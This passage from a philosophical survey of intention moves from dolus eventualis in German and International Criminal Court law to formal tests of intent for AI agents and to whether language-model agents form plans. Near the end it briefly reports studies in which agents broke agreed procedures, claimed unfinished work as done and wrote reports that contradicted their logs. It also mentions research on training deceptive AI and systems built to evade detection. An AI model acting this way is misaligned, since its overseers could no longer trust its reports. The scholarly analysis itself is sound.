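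Badar objects that the possibility theory eliminates conscious negligence, because it implies that every driver who recognised a serious danger intended the resulting accident. This is the best argument for requiring acceptance as well as knowledge. The driver and the robbers both saw that someone might die, but it seems wrong to say that the driver intended to kill.

However, the robbers did not approve of the death in any ordinary sense. If they accepted it, this was only because they took the danger seriously and still went on. By that standard, the driver seems to have accepted the motorcyclist's death too, since he also knew the danger and went on. Unlike the robbers, he trusted there would be no crash, but that looks like a difference in belief. If so, we could describe both cases by how seriously each offender took the possibility of death, without mentioning acceptance. *The Fault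 Element in the History of German Criminal Theory* similarly interprets the leather belt decision as a turn from will towards knowledge. Taylor, in *Concepts of Intention in German Criminal Law* (2004), concludes that the element of will is implausible and advises other European countries not to adopt it.

Acceptance might still add something if it meant being willing to go on even if the harm were certain. This definition would distinguish two people with different commitments who estimated the same risk. But the robbers might have stopped if they had known that the man would die, so a court using this definition might acquit them of intentional killing. The court would also have to decide what someone would have done in circumstances he never faced.

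In practice, German judges often infer acceptance from the danger. They more readily conclude that someone accepted a harm if he did something extremely dangerous and can't realistically claim to have expected no harm. Acceptance therefore matters most when the risk is smaller. In a later case, a man who knew about the danger of passing on HIV had unprotected sex. The risk of infection was relatively low, though significant. The Federal Court of Justice held that he had not accepted his partner's death, because people have a natural inhibition against killing and he would not have overcome it. This decision is difficult to reconcile with the leather belt case if knowingly going ahead is enough for acceptance.

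### The disagreement at the International Criminal Court

Judges at the International Criminal Court had to decide whether *dolus eventualis* was enough under the court's statute. Under Article 30, a person intends a consequence if he "means to cause" it or "is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". This clearly covers second-degree intent. In Badar's example, a soldier destroys a building knowing that there are civilians inside, and under the article he intends to kill them even though he does not wish to.

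In 2007 a panel of judges considered the case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader whom prosecutors accused of recruiting child soldiers. The panel held that the article also covered *dolus eventualis*. If the risk was substantial, judges could infer from a suspect's decision to go ahead that he had accepted the harm, but if the risk was low, he must have accepted the harm clearly or expressly. The panel excluded recklessness because a person can be reckless without accepting the result. A year later, in another case, the judges declined to say whether the article covered *dolus eventualis* because they did not need to rely on it.

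A different panel rejected the wider reading in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, another Congolese leader. In the International Criminal Court's *Decision Pursuant to Article 61(7)(a) and (b) of the Rome Statute* (2009), the judges gave several reasons:

- The article says that a consequence "will occur", and the drafters could have written "may occur" if they had meant to include mere possibilities.
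- An early draft contained the same wording along with a separate paragraph on recklessness, so the drafters evidently did not think the wording already covered recklessness. They later deleted the paragraph.
- The statute requires judges to interpret definitions of crimes strictly.

The judges therefore required the suspect to be aware that the crime was virtually certain. Under this standard, they found that Bemba lacked the intent needed to be a joint perpetrator, and went on to consider his responsibility as a commander.

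The German jurist Kai Ambos replied that some theories of *dolus eventualis* depend mainly on knowledge and might fit the article. But a version that required near certainty would hardly differ from second-degree intent. Badar argued for including *dolus eventualis* because civilians are often the main victims of modern wars, and suggested that judges could give lighter sentences where an offender's will was weaker. His argument is a reason to want a different statute, but it does little to show that "will occur" means "may occur". Porro (2017), in *ICC Statute Article 30(2)(b)*, gives an example of what the narrower reading leaves out: a person who carries out a strike near a civilian settlement, knowing there is some likelihood of civilian casualties.

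The appeal judges in Lubanga's case also adopted the stricter standard. They held that virtual certainty is enough, since nobody can be absolutely certain about the future, and criticised the trial judges for using the word "risk" (International Criminal Court, 2014). Lubanga still lost on this point, because they thought it virtually certain that his plan to build an army would lead to the recruitment of children under fifteen.

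### The builder's legal position

Suppose it were a crime to wake people at night or damage their cables, and add a variant in which the builder suspects that there is a cable behind the plaster but drills without checking. The three systems would classify his acts roughly as follows:

| What the builder does | Model Penal Code | English law | German law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the hole | Purpose | Direct intention | First-degree intent |
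| Wakes the neighbours | Knowledge | Oblique intention | Second-degree intent |
| Variant: cuts a cable he suspected was there | Recklessness | Recklessness | *Dolus eventualis* if he accepted the damage, otherwise negligence |
| Cuts a cable he had no reason to suspect | No fault | No fault | No fault |

The variant assumes that he had no good reason to take the risk. The builder's regret about the neighbours does not change his classification, because he was practically certain that he would wake them. Regret could matter for the suspected cable under German law, but only if it showed that he had not accepted the damage.

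### Degrees of intention or degrees of fault

These classes may seem to support the view that intention comes in degrees. Lawyers speak of first-degree and second-degree intent, and in 2009 the International Criminal Court ranked the forms of intent by how strong the element of will is relative to that of knowledge. Badar quotes the Egyptian scholar Abou el Magd Aly Eisa, who described *dolus eventualis* as involving the will in its weakest form.

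But the three forms cannot be ranked simply by how much the person wills the harm. Second-degree intent requires near certainty and no particular attitude to the harm, whereas *dolus eventualis* requires less certainty but also acceptance. The builder has second-degree intent to wake his neighbours even if he hates doing so. If he suspects there is a cable and is content to cut it, he has only *dolus eventualis*, although he minds that damage less than he minds waking his neighbours.

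The boundaries also differ between countries in ways that have little to do with offenders' minds. The same act, done in the same state of mind, may count as intentional in Germany and reckless in England. French law places *dol éventuel*, its nearest equivalent to *dolus eventualis*, between intention and negligence. The labels depend partly on which other categories each system has and on how severely lawmakers want to punish such offenders. Similarly, Roughley regards murder and manslaughter as breaches of the same prohibition for which offenders are responsible to different extents.

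A partial intention does not lower the legal grade of fault, though it should if the grades measured degrees of intention. Millie posts a bomb to a couple, hoping to kill one or the other. On Holton's definition, she has only a partial intention to kill the husband, but if he opens the parcel and dies, she has killed him with purpose, the highest level of fault. The builder has no intention, even a partial one, of waking anyone, yet his fault is only one level lower.

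## Formal tests of intent for artificial agents

Courts infer a defendant's intent from what he did and said, because they cannot observe it directly. A computer program is easier to examine, because researchers can sometimes read its estimates of what will happen, or run it again in slightly different circumstances and compare what it does. Several groups have therefore written definitions of intent exact enough to apply to software. Whether software can have real intentions is a separate question, but anyone who writes such a definition has to decide how to classify tolerated side effects, and these groups disagree on that.

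### Definitions taken from criminal law

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) starts from the law because programmers need a definition that courts are likely to share. To satisfy it, an agent must be able to choose actions that change the world around it, predict their results with its own causal model, make plans, and prefer some states of the world to others. Courts also need an accurate model of the world to compare with the agent's.

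Ashton then lists twelve requirements for a definition of intent:

- The agent can intend only what it is aware of, or could be.
- It must have a choice of actions.
- It must act. Someone who plans to buy a lottery ticket does not yet intend to win.
- Its action must be causally linked to the result, so a football spectator with no influence on the match cannot intend a win.
- It must foresee that the action can have this result.
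- A directly intended result need only be foreseeable, not likely.
- An agent that intends an end also intends the necessary means.
- It can obliquely intend side effects.
- It can intend a future result only if it is committed to the future action.
- Its own judgements of cause and likelihood are the ones that count.
- It must have the intent at the time of acting.
- Intent does not depend on success.

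Under Ashton's definition, an agent directly intends a result if it had a choice, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause it, and aimed at it. But the aim can be "implicit", which requires only that, by the agent's own estimate, some other available action was less likely to cause the result. Ashton allows this because courts often infer aims from conduct. For example, someone who points a loaded gun at another person's head and fires can't easily deny meaning harm.

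This clause is far too broad as part of a definition. A delivery driver foresees a slight risk of an accident and could have avoided it by staying at home, so by this clause he directly intends any accident he has. Ashton makes the related point that an autonomous car following such a rule might never leave the garage. The clause is more plausible as a rule about evidence, and on that reading direct intent covers only the results the agent explicitly aims at and the means to them.

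A separate definition covers nearly certain side effects. An agent obliquely intends a result if it intends some other result and believes the first is almost certain to follow, either from the action or from the intended result. Suppose someone puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance, knowing it has only a 10 per cent chance of exploding. The passengers' deaths are not nearly certain to follow from planting the bomb, but they are nearly certain to follow if the plane blows up as planned, so the bomber obliquely intends them. He would still obliquely intend them if the police had secretly sold him a fake bomb, because the definition depends only on his own estimates.

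The definition therefore adopts a limited version of the view that people intentionally bring about what they knowingly accept. It is narrower than Sidgwick's because it excludes side effects that the agent thinks are only fairly likely.

Ashton also considers programs that are no longer learning. Such a program responds to every situation in a fixed way, so if it would commit a crime in some foreseeable situation, it seems to have the intent from the day someone switches it on. Ashton compares this to "pre-crime" in *Minority Report* and warns that it could cause unexpected problems. A program might also deliberately leave itself only one option before doing harm. It would then have no choice when it did the harm, so it would not meet the definition.

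### What the agent would stop working for

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, do not count side effects as intended, however certain they are. On their test, an agent intended to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would have made that action just as good for the agent. The test is based on the idea that people stop working for something once they would get it anyway.

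In their main example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose Bob assigns a utility of 100 to the payout, −20 to the trouble and risk of starting the fire, and −5 to the loss of the car.

| What happens | Value to Bob |
|---|---|
| He burns the garage | 100 − 20 − 5 = 75 |
| He leaves it alone | 0 |
| He leaves it alone but gets the payout anyway | 100 |
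| He leaves it alone but the car is destroyed anyway | −5 |
| He leaves it alone but it catches fire by itself | 100 − 5 = 95 |

Bob intended to get the payout, because he would do better to leave the garage alone if the payout were guaranteed (100 against 75). He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still do better to burn the garage even if the loss of the car were guaranteed (75 against −5). The last row shows that means also count as intended under the test. Bob intended the garage to burn, because he wouldn't start the fire if it were going to burn anyway.

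These verdicts match those of the plan-based view and Bratman's tests. Bob's feelings about the car don't change the verdict as long as he doesn't welcome its loss. If he didn't care about the car at all, burning the garage would be worth 80 and a guaranteed loss of the car would be worth nothing, so he still would not intend the loss. But in the surveys, people were more willing to call a harm intentional when the agent was indifferent to it than when he regretted it.

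People often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Ward and colleagues therefore allow a set of outcomes to pass the test together, provided that no smaller part of the set would pass. This condition excludes most side effects that the agent welcomes. If Bob would enjoy the loss of Alice's car by 5, burning the garage is worth 85 to him, and a guaranteed payout, worth 100, is still enough to stop him. If he would enjoy it by 30, burning is worth 110, and only a guarantee of both the payout and the loss of the car, worth 130 together, would stop him, so he intends both.

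The verdict changes when his enjoyment passes 20, the cost of starting the fire, because he would then burn the garage for the sake of the car alone. Intending is all-or-nothing on this test, although it depends on quantities that come in degrees. It is less clear that the test identifies his actual reason, since, as Rozeboom argued, a person can want and expect an effect without making it her end.

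### Testing for intent by changing the situation

The calculation for Bob uses his values and beliefs, which are hard to discover in a real AI system. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second version of the test that looks only at behaviour. An observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent then acts differently. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that would choose the best policy after any such change, and that changes its policy only to do strictly better. (A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation.)

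They apply the behavioural test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. One program had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end of the level, so it had not intended to get the coin. Another program, trained with the coin in many different places, no longer ran to the end when the coin was in front of it, so it had intended to get the coin.

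They also tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They told it to make a user say "banana", and it dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped when the user mentioned a banana, but not when the user mentioned an apple. By the test, it intended to make the user say "banana" and did not intend to make the user say "apple".

Another result is harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. A simple reading of the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, because its behaviour changed once his knowledge was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised the recipe until the user named it, or that naming it made harmlessness more important to the model than helpfulness. In either case, the added sentence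 did more than guarantee an outcome, and GPT-4 refused for some reason other than the user already having the knowledge.

A simple version of the test can also misclassify a precaution as an aim. Suppose the builder wraps his drill in a blanket to spare the neighbours, but wakes them anyway. If someone had told him beforehand that they were already awake, he would have left the blanket off. Because his behaviour changes, the test counts waking them as intended, even though he was trying to let them sleep. The full definition avoids this mistake by guaranteeing outcomes only in the circumstances where they matter to the agent's choice. That is easy in a mathematical model but hard to do by adding a sentence to a prompt.

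### Yes-or-no intention and degrees of blame

The test of guaranteeing an outcome develops an earlier proposal. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) distinguishes three things an agent can intend, and treats intending each of them as all-or-nothing.

An agent intended an *act* if it had alternatives and expected none of them to turn out better. Davidson's climber, whose grip loosens at the thought of dropping his companion, did not intend to let go, because by then he had no alternative.

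An agent intends to *affect* a variable if some alternative would be at least as good as the chosen act, were the variable fixed at the value that act would give it. As in the later test, several variables may have to be fixed together, but no unnecessary ones may be included. The verdict depends on which alternatives we consider. For example, a man takes a job that earns him $1,000 (worth 5 to him) and impresses his girlfriend (worth 3), but takes effort (worth -1). He could have taken another job with the same pay and effort that would have pleased his parents (worth 2) instead. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend. Compared with the other job, he intends only to impress her. This resembles Peet's idea that people intend one thing rather than another, but here whoever applies the definition chooses the comparison.

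An agent intends to *bring about* a particular result if it intends to affect the matter and that result is the best of those it thinks possible. A surgeon performing a dangerous operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, and intends to bring about the cure but not the death.

Ward and colleagues object to this last definition with the example of a program that chooses videos to keep a user watching. The best result for the program would be for the user to fall asleep with the app running, but the program can't make this happen. Under the definition, the program still intends the user to fall asleep, because that is the best result, and doesn't intend the ordinary watching that it chose the videos to produce. Under their own test, the program intends the ordinary watching and doesn't intend the user to fall asleep.

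Blameworthiness, unlike intention, has degrees on this account. To calculate it, we compare the chosen act with each alternative. We take the amount by which the act made the harm more likely, and multiply it by a fraction that is smaller the more costly the alternative would have been:

blameworthiness = (chance of harm from the act − chance from the alternative) × (*N* − extra cost of the alternative) / *N*

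We use the alternative that gives the highest figure. *N* is a number larger than the cost of any available act, and the larger it is, the less weight we give to costs. Suppose that six people are about to die, and that pulling a lever would have an 80 per cent chance of saving the sixth but could not save the other five. If pulling it costs nothing extra, a person who does nothing is blameworthy to degree 0 for each of the first five deaths and 0.8 for the sixth.

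Bob did not intend to destroy Alice's car, but he is blameworthy to degree 1 for destroying it, because the car would have been safe if he had done nothing, and doing nothing was less burdensome. These definitions are therefore consistent with Mele's view that a person can be fully to blame for an effect he did not aim at. They also account for degrees of blame without using degrees of intention.

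Neither this account nor the later test solves the closeness problem. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that someone diverts onto a loop of track, where hitting a man will stop it before it reaches five others. If the model has separate variables for the man being hit and the man dying, the agent intends to hit him but not to kill him. If one variable covers both, the agent intends his death. They say a single variable is appropriate if the agent can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. This is reasonable, but it means someone has to decide the disputed point before applying the definition.

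### The intention quotient

A different approach ignores the agent's values and looks only at how its behaviour affects the chance of an outcome. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each and the probabilities of what follows. From a given state they calculate three chances of reaching the outcome: the lowest that any policy could achieve (*P*min), the highest (*P*max), and the chance under the agent's actual policy (*P*). Then

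intention quotient = (*P* − *P*min) / (*P*max − *P*min).

The quotient is 0 if the agent does as much as possible to avoid the outcome and 1 if it does as much as possible to reach it. Suppose a car has a 0.1 chance of hitting a pedestrian if it does everything it can to avoid her and a 0.9 chance if it does everything it can to hit her. If its actual chance is 0.7, the quotient is (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75.

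The denominator, which Cano Córdoba and colleagues call the scope of agency, measures how much difference the agent could make. The quotient is undefined if the scope is zero, and a high quotient means little if the scope is very small. On ice, for example, the lowest and highest chances might be 0.90 and 0.92. A car with a chance of 0.919 would then score 0.95, although no driver could have done much better.

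To combine quotients from several moments, the method therefore weights each one by the scope of agency at that moment. If the car's quotient is 0.75 when its scope is 0.8 and 0.25 when its scope is 0.2, the combined quotient is (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25)/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.65. Users of the method then choose cut-offs. In their case study, Cano Córdoba and colleagues required an average scope of at least 0.5, and then counted a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intentional behaviour and one of at most 0.25 as evidence of non-intentional behaviour. In all other cases, they concluded that there wasn't enough evidence.

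The case study is a simulated accident in which a car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road after a parked truck has blocked the view. The car's quotient was 0.73, but its scope of agency was only 0.18, so the accident alone was inconclusive. The researchers then varied the ice, the visibility and the pedestrian's caution. Across 21 versions of the scene, the quotient averaged 0.84 and the scope reached 0.50, which was enough to count as evidence that the car hit the pedestrian intentionally. They also compared this driver with two others. The three final quotients were 0.86, 0.53 and 0.14, and the case of the driver with 0.53 was still undecided after 100 versions.

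The doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) explains how the drivers worked. The first was programmed to reach the end of the street and to hit the pedestrian if an opportunity arose, the second ignored the pedestrian, and the third was cautious. The quotient therefore ranked them correctly. But the thesis describes the tested accident and the first driver as handcrafted to illustrate the method, and it leaves for later work whether people would judge the drivers the same way.

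The second driver ignored the pedestrian, so its score of 0.53 is not a degree of intention to hit her. Cano Córdoba proves that an agent's quotients for reaching and avoiding an outcome always add up to 1. If they were degrees of intention, the driver would intend to hit the pedestrian to degree 0.53 and to miss her to degree 0.47. Goldstein's degrees of intention had a similar problem with the builder and his neighbours. The undecided verdict means only that the evidence is insufficient, so it is not a third class of act.

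### High scores without an aim

A merely tolerated harm can score very high, even though the reckless driver's score was middling. Alice's car was certain to be destroyed if Bob burned the garage and safe if he did not. His quotient for destroying it is therefore (1 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 1, the same as if he had set the fire to destroy the car. The scope of agency is also 1, so under this method the evidence of intentional behaviour would be the strongest possible.

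The builder's case is similar. Suppose the neighbours have a 0.05 chance of waking if he doesn't drill, 0.95 if he drills normally and 0.99 if he makes as much noise as he can. His quotient for waking them is 0.90/0.94, or about 0.96. The reckless driver scored lower because its route only sometimes led to a collision. A side effect scores high when the agent's plan makes it nearly certain, regardless of what the agent wants.

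Cano Córdoba recognises part of this problem. A car that misreads 30 speed-limit signs as 80 would appear to be speeding intentionally, although it was trying to keep to the limit. Cano Córdoba replies that such a car is as dangerous to other people as one that speeds on purpose. That may justify holding its manufacturer to account, but it doesn't show that the car was aiming to break the limit. Cano Córdoba also expects recklessness and negligence to produce middling scores, but Bob's case is a counterexample.

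Some changes in circumstances can distinguish intended effects from those the agent merely tolerated. If Alice had parked down the street, Bob would have burned the garage and left her car alone if he wanted only the insurance, but would have gone after the car if he wanted to destroy it. His quotient for the car would fall to 0 in the first case and stay high in the second. Changing the weather or the hour of the fire would not distinguish them, so the tester already needs some idea of what else the agent might have been aiming at.

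The score also depends on which policies we compare. Cano Córdoba and colleagues exclude unrealistic ones, such as cars that stop when nobody is near. Suppose we compare the builder only with builders who finish the handrail, and the quietest of them would still have a 0.60 chance of waking the neighbours. He then scores 0.35/0.39, or about 0.90. If he wrapped his drill in a blanket and reduced the chance to 0.65, he would score 0.05/0.39, or about 0.13. The quotient now measures how little care he took to avoid waking them. This is useful because Duff thought that precautions can affect whether someone does harm intentionally, but it still doesn't measure what the builder was aiming at.

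### The builder under each test

The definitions give the following verdicts on the two things the builder does that philosophers find hard to classify.

| Test | Waking the neighbours | Striking the post by a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Ashton (explicit aims only) | Obliquely intended | Directly intended |
| Ward and colleagues | Not intended | Intended |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Not intended, though he may be to blame | Intended |
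| Intention quotient | Evidence of intentional behaviour | Depends on the model |

The lucky guess counts as intended on the first three tests because none of them requires much control. Ashton borrows the example of an assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss, and says that he still intends the death. Otherwise people could try long shots with impunity. To apply the test of guaranteeing an outcome, suppose that striking the post is worth 100 to the builder, that drilling subtracts 2, and that he has one chance in ten. Drilling is then worth 0.1 × 100 − 2 = 8. If the bracket were guaranteed to be fixed without drilling whenever the post was where he had guessed, leaving the wall alone would be worth 0.1 × 100 = 10. He would then choose not to drill, so on this test he intended to strike the post.

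These are tests of what an agent intends, so a defender of a control threshold could accept all three verdicts and still deny that the builder strikes the post intentionally. Ward and colleagues go further and say that an agent "intentionally causes" any outcome that passes their test. They exclude successes to which the agent made no difference. For example, if a spy signals a submarine to steer into a minefield, but the signal never arrives and the submarine goes there by chance, the spy has not caused this intentionally.

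Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition works less well when success is unlikely. It implies that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the top prize, though they admit that we would normally say he "hopes" to. Their conclusion about the builder also depends on comparing drilling with leaving the wall alone. If the alternatives include drilling in nine other spots that are just as likely to hide the post, he has an equally good alternative even when no outcome is guaranteed. The definition then implies that he doesn't intend to affect anything, even though he is trying hard to strike the post.

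The quotient can lead to three different conclusions about the guess. If the post's position is random in the model and no policy can take it into account, the best possible policy succeeds one time in ten, and so does the builder's. His quotient is 1, but his scope of agency is only 0.1, so there isn't enough evidence. If the position is part of the state of the world, the best policy always finds the post. In the actual state the builder finds it too, so his quotient and scope are both 1, which is evidence of intentional behaviour. But averaged over the ten places where the post might be, his quotient is 0.1, which is evidence of non-intentional behaviour. Requiring a minimum scope works like a control threshold, and it would also exclude Brown's one-in-six chance of killing Smith with the revolver.

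These tests can also fail to detect that an agent succeeded by an unplanned route. A causal model with variables only for the gunman's shot and his victim's death can't distinguish death by the bullet from death by trampling in a pig stampede. The quotient has the same limitation unless the chosen outcome specifies the route, because it depends only on the chance of that outcome.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

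Recent work has developed both the quotient and the test of guaranteeing an outcome. Cano Córdoba's 2025 thesis adds a definition of commitment. An agent is committed to an outcome if, from some moment on, its quotient stays high whenever the outcome is within reach but not yet assured. This reflects the idea that an intention persists until the agent succeeds or has to give up. But a tolerated effect can also meet this condition. The builder's quotient for waking the neighbours could stay near 0.96 until they woke, even though he would do nothing more to wake them if they slept through the noise.

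Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, use a definition of deception by Ward and colleagues to decide which research needs special safeguards. A project comes under their scheme only if the system intentionally causes someone's decision or action, that person accepts something false, and the system does not operate as though it were true. They sort these projects into four levels of risk, from games in which players expect to be fooled to systems designed to evade detection. A project's level depends on the harm the system could do, not on the researchers' intentions.

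A tolerated effect can therefore count as deception. As Starace and colleagues state the definition, the system must intentionally cause the decision but need not aim at the false belief. Suppose a sales program is designed to get customers to buy an insurance policy, and its wording leaves them believing the policy covers floods, which the program's own calculations treat as excluded. The program would meet the definition even if the customers would have bought the policy without that belief, so that the belief was neither the program's goal nor a means to it.

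## Whether AI agents have the plans these accounts require

A formal test yields a result for any system whose behaviour researchers can model, whether or not the system has intentions in the philosophers' sense. The main views require more. On the Simple View, an agent acts intentionally only if it is committed to a plan. On the view that people intentionally do whatever they knowingly accept, an agent needs a conception of its act that includes effects it isn't aiming at. Those who put tolerated side effects in a third class need to know both what the agent plans and what it expects. If acting intentionally requires control, the agent must also succeed reliably, and because of what it was trying to do.

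Language-model agents are the AI systems most likely to have the plans these accounts require. These programs repeatedly call a language model and let it use tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, to carry out a multi-step task.

Control is the easiest requirement to test, because researchers can run the same agent many times in slightly different conditions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) did this with an agent that had to reach a goal on a grid. The agent did worse on harder grids, but changes that didn't affect the difficulty made little difference. Shepherd's account of control requires this kind of reliability. But a thermostat is reliable too, and Shepherd also requires the behaviour to match a plan.

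There is fairly good evidence that language models represent the situations they deal with. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe a model that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. Researchers trained a second program to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity, and the second program was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.

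To expect an effect, an agent must represent what its own act would cause, which takes more than representing a board. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) draws on Judea Pearl's work on causation to argue that language models can't learn causal relations at all. That is hard to believe of a coding agent, which changes a program, runs a test, sees it fail and changes the program again. The agent gets direct evidence of what its acts cause, and could hardly finish the job without using that evidence.

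### Commitment

Goldstein and Levinstein think coding agents provide striking evidence of plans. These agents break a goal into smaller ones, often write out a list of steps, follow it, and try something else when a step fails. Interpretationist philosophers hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if these best explain its complex behaviour. They could naturally say that an agent's list expresses its intentions.

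Goldstein and Levinstein also give several reasons for doubt. The agent's goals come from a user's instructions. Each session starts without memories of earlier ones. Training, the operator's instructions and the user's request all influence the agent at once, so its apparent goals may be a patchwork of competing tendencies.

The first two reasons are weak. The builder would still intend to put up the handrail if his employer had told him to. An intention also doesn't have to outlast the job, and some agents do keep lasting records. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes agents in a simulated town that store their beliefs, desires and plans as text, and revise their plans each day based on what they remember.

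The patchwork is a more serious problem, especially because slightly rewording a request can greatly change a model's behaviour. Bratman's planners don't drop their intentions for no reason. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Each session may produce a separate agent with its own goals, or the varied behaviour may serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. The first reply seems adequate for classifying a single act, since we need to know only what the agent was committed to at the time. But it doesn't help if the agent's goals shift within the session. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open.

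Another approach is to look for intentions inside the model. In an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, the philosopher Iwan Williams describes comparing two kinds of internal representation with five features of human intentions. Intentions direct behaviour, can concern the near or distant future, can be more or less abstract, involve commitment, and contribute to planning.

One of Williams's examples comes from Anthropic's research on how its model Claude writes rhymes. Given a line ending in "grab it", Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". A representation of "rabbit" was active before Claude began the second line, and it influenced both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. Maar and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found similar planning in much smaller models. When they altered a model's internal activity at the end of the first line, they could change both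 the rhyme and the words before it.

This looks like choosing an end and then finding the means, but Williams points out that representations of other rhymes, such as "habit", were active at the same time, and all of them seemed to influence the line. The model also picks each word partly at random, so it might end the line differently on another run. Intentions, unlike desires, are supposed to be consistent with one another. Williams therefore thinks that such representations bias the model towards an outcome without committing it to one, and that whether language models have intentions may have no clear yes-or-no answer.

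The rival rhymes resemble Holton's partial intentions because they are alternative ways of finishing the same couplet. But each word's probability isn't a degree of intention, just as the builder's chance of striking the post wasn't.

An agent could also be committed to a plan even if no single representation inside its model amounts to that commitment, which might lie in how the whole system behaves over an hour's work. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that attempts to match a model's internal parts to beliefs or intentions are too fragile, and that researchers should ground the question in behaviour. Bratman's tests suit this approach. We can block the agent's route and see whether it looks for another, or offer it a second task that conflicts with the first.

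### Sampling and choosing

Some philosophers think that no such evidence could be enough. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that can take on commitments and regard its actions as its own, and that such an agent needs "intrinsic intentionality". "Intentionality" here means the way a thought is about something, rather than doing things on purpose. A person's thought that there is a dog in the yard is about the dog for that person, but a thermometer reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. Keshet holds that the same is true of a language model's output.

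According to Keshet, a language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and then draws one. This randomness makes the output vary, but it doesn't amount to choosing. Keshet says the same of models that write out their reasoning first. Such a model may generate several answers and keep the most frequent one, but it doesn't recognise any of them as supported by reasons.

Keshet is right that drawing a word at random isn't choosing it, but this doesn't show that the model lacks a plan, because a plan may be part of what makes some words more probable than others. We can also remove the randomness by always taking the most probable word, and nobody would think that this gave the model intentions or took them away. Keshet's argument therefore depends on the claim about intrinsic intentionality. Keshet supports that claim partly by saying that models trained only on text have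 no contact with what the words refer to, and that models which also process images still rely mostly on text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that text carries a lot of information about the processes that produced it, and that a capable model can form hypotheses about those processes.

Keshet's conclusion is also about moral responsibility, which requires more than acting intentionally. A two-year-old who throws a cup on the floor to see it break does so intentionally, but few people would hold the child morally responsible.

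Others doubt specifically that language models have intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if certain kinds of intention lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have these. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the forms of agency people attribute to them. It also surveys a theory that a model's words can be about things because the model maps its internal states onto the world. Even if true, that theory doesn't settle whether the model does the mapping intentionally.

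### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which seems to provide the kind of answer Anscombe's question "Why?" was meant to elicit. If an agent writes "I will delete the old files to make room for the backup", the sentence appears to state the agent's end and means.

The text an agent writes about its plan could be part of the plan as well as a report of it. The model takes its earlier text as input when it writes more, so a step listed at the start can guide what the agent does an hour later, much as a shopping list guides someone with a poor memory.

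But a model may not use the text as it appears to, even when writing it can improve performance. In 2025, Stechly, Kambhampati and colleagues found that whether a model's written steps made sense could have little to do with whether its answer was right. Models could even do better after training on invalid or nonsensical steps.

An agent's explanations after it acts are weaker evidence. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that models may make up claims about their own mental states, since their training data contain many examples of people describing such states. *Empty Commitments* (2026) cites studies in which agents agreed to follow a procedure and then broke it, claimed to have finished work they hadn't finished, or wrote reports that didn't match the logs of their actions.

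The best check is to change the written plan and see whether the agent's behaviour changes too. If researchers delete a step and the agent no longer takes it, the plan was guiding the agent. If the agent still takes it, the text was probably only commentary. Side effects are harder to judge, because an agent that never mentions an effect may still have represented it, just as the builder may drill without mentioning the neighbours. But if the agent writes beforehand that a change will lock other users out, and then makes the change, that is good evidence that it expected this effect.

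### Measuring functional intentionality

A proposal from May 2026 avoids the question whether AI systems really have intentions. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, define "functional intentionality" as a pattern of behaviour, and they stress that it doesn't imply consciousness, moral agency or legal personhood. Their Functional Intentionality Test scores a system from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions:

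- **Purpose:** its behaviour is organised around a stable objective.
- **Foresight:** it anticipates the later consequences of what it does.
- **Volition:** it starts things itself, beyond what the prompt asks for.
- **Temporal commitment:** it keeps to a plan over time and despite interruptions.
- **Coherence:** its steps and explanations fit together as means and ends.

The overall score is the average of the five. A score below 1 is level 0, from 1 up to 2 is level 1, from 2 up to 3 is level 2, from 3 up to 3.6 is level 3, and anything higher is level 4. Chiappetta and Mahari imagine an assistant that drafts contracts, revises them without being told to and suggests negotiating positions. They score it at about 3.0, just inside level 3, and recommend that a lawyer approve the key clauses.

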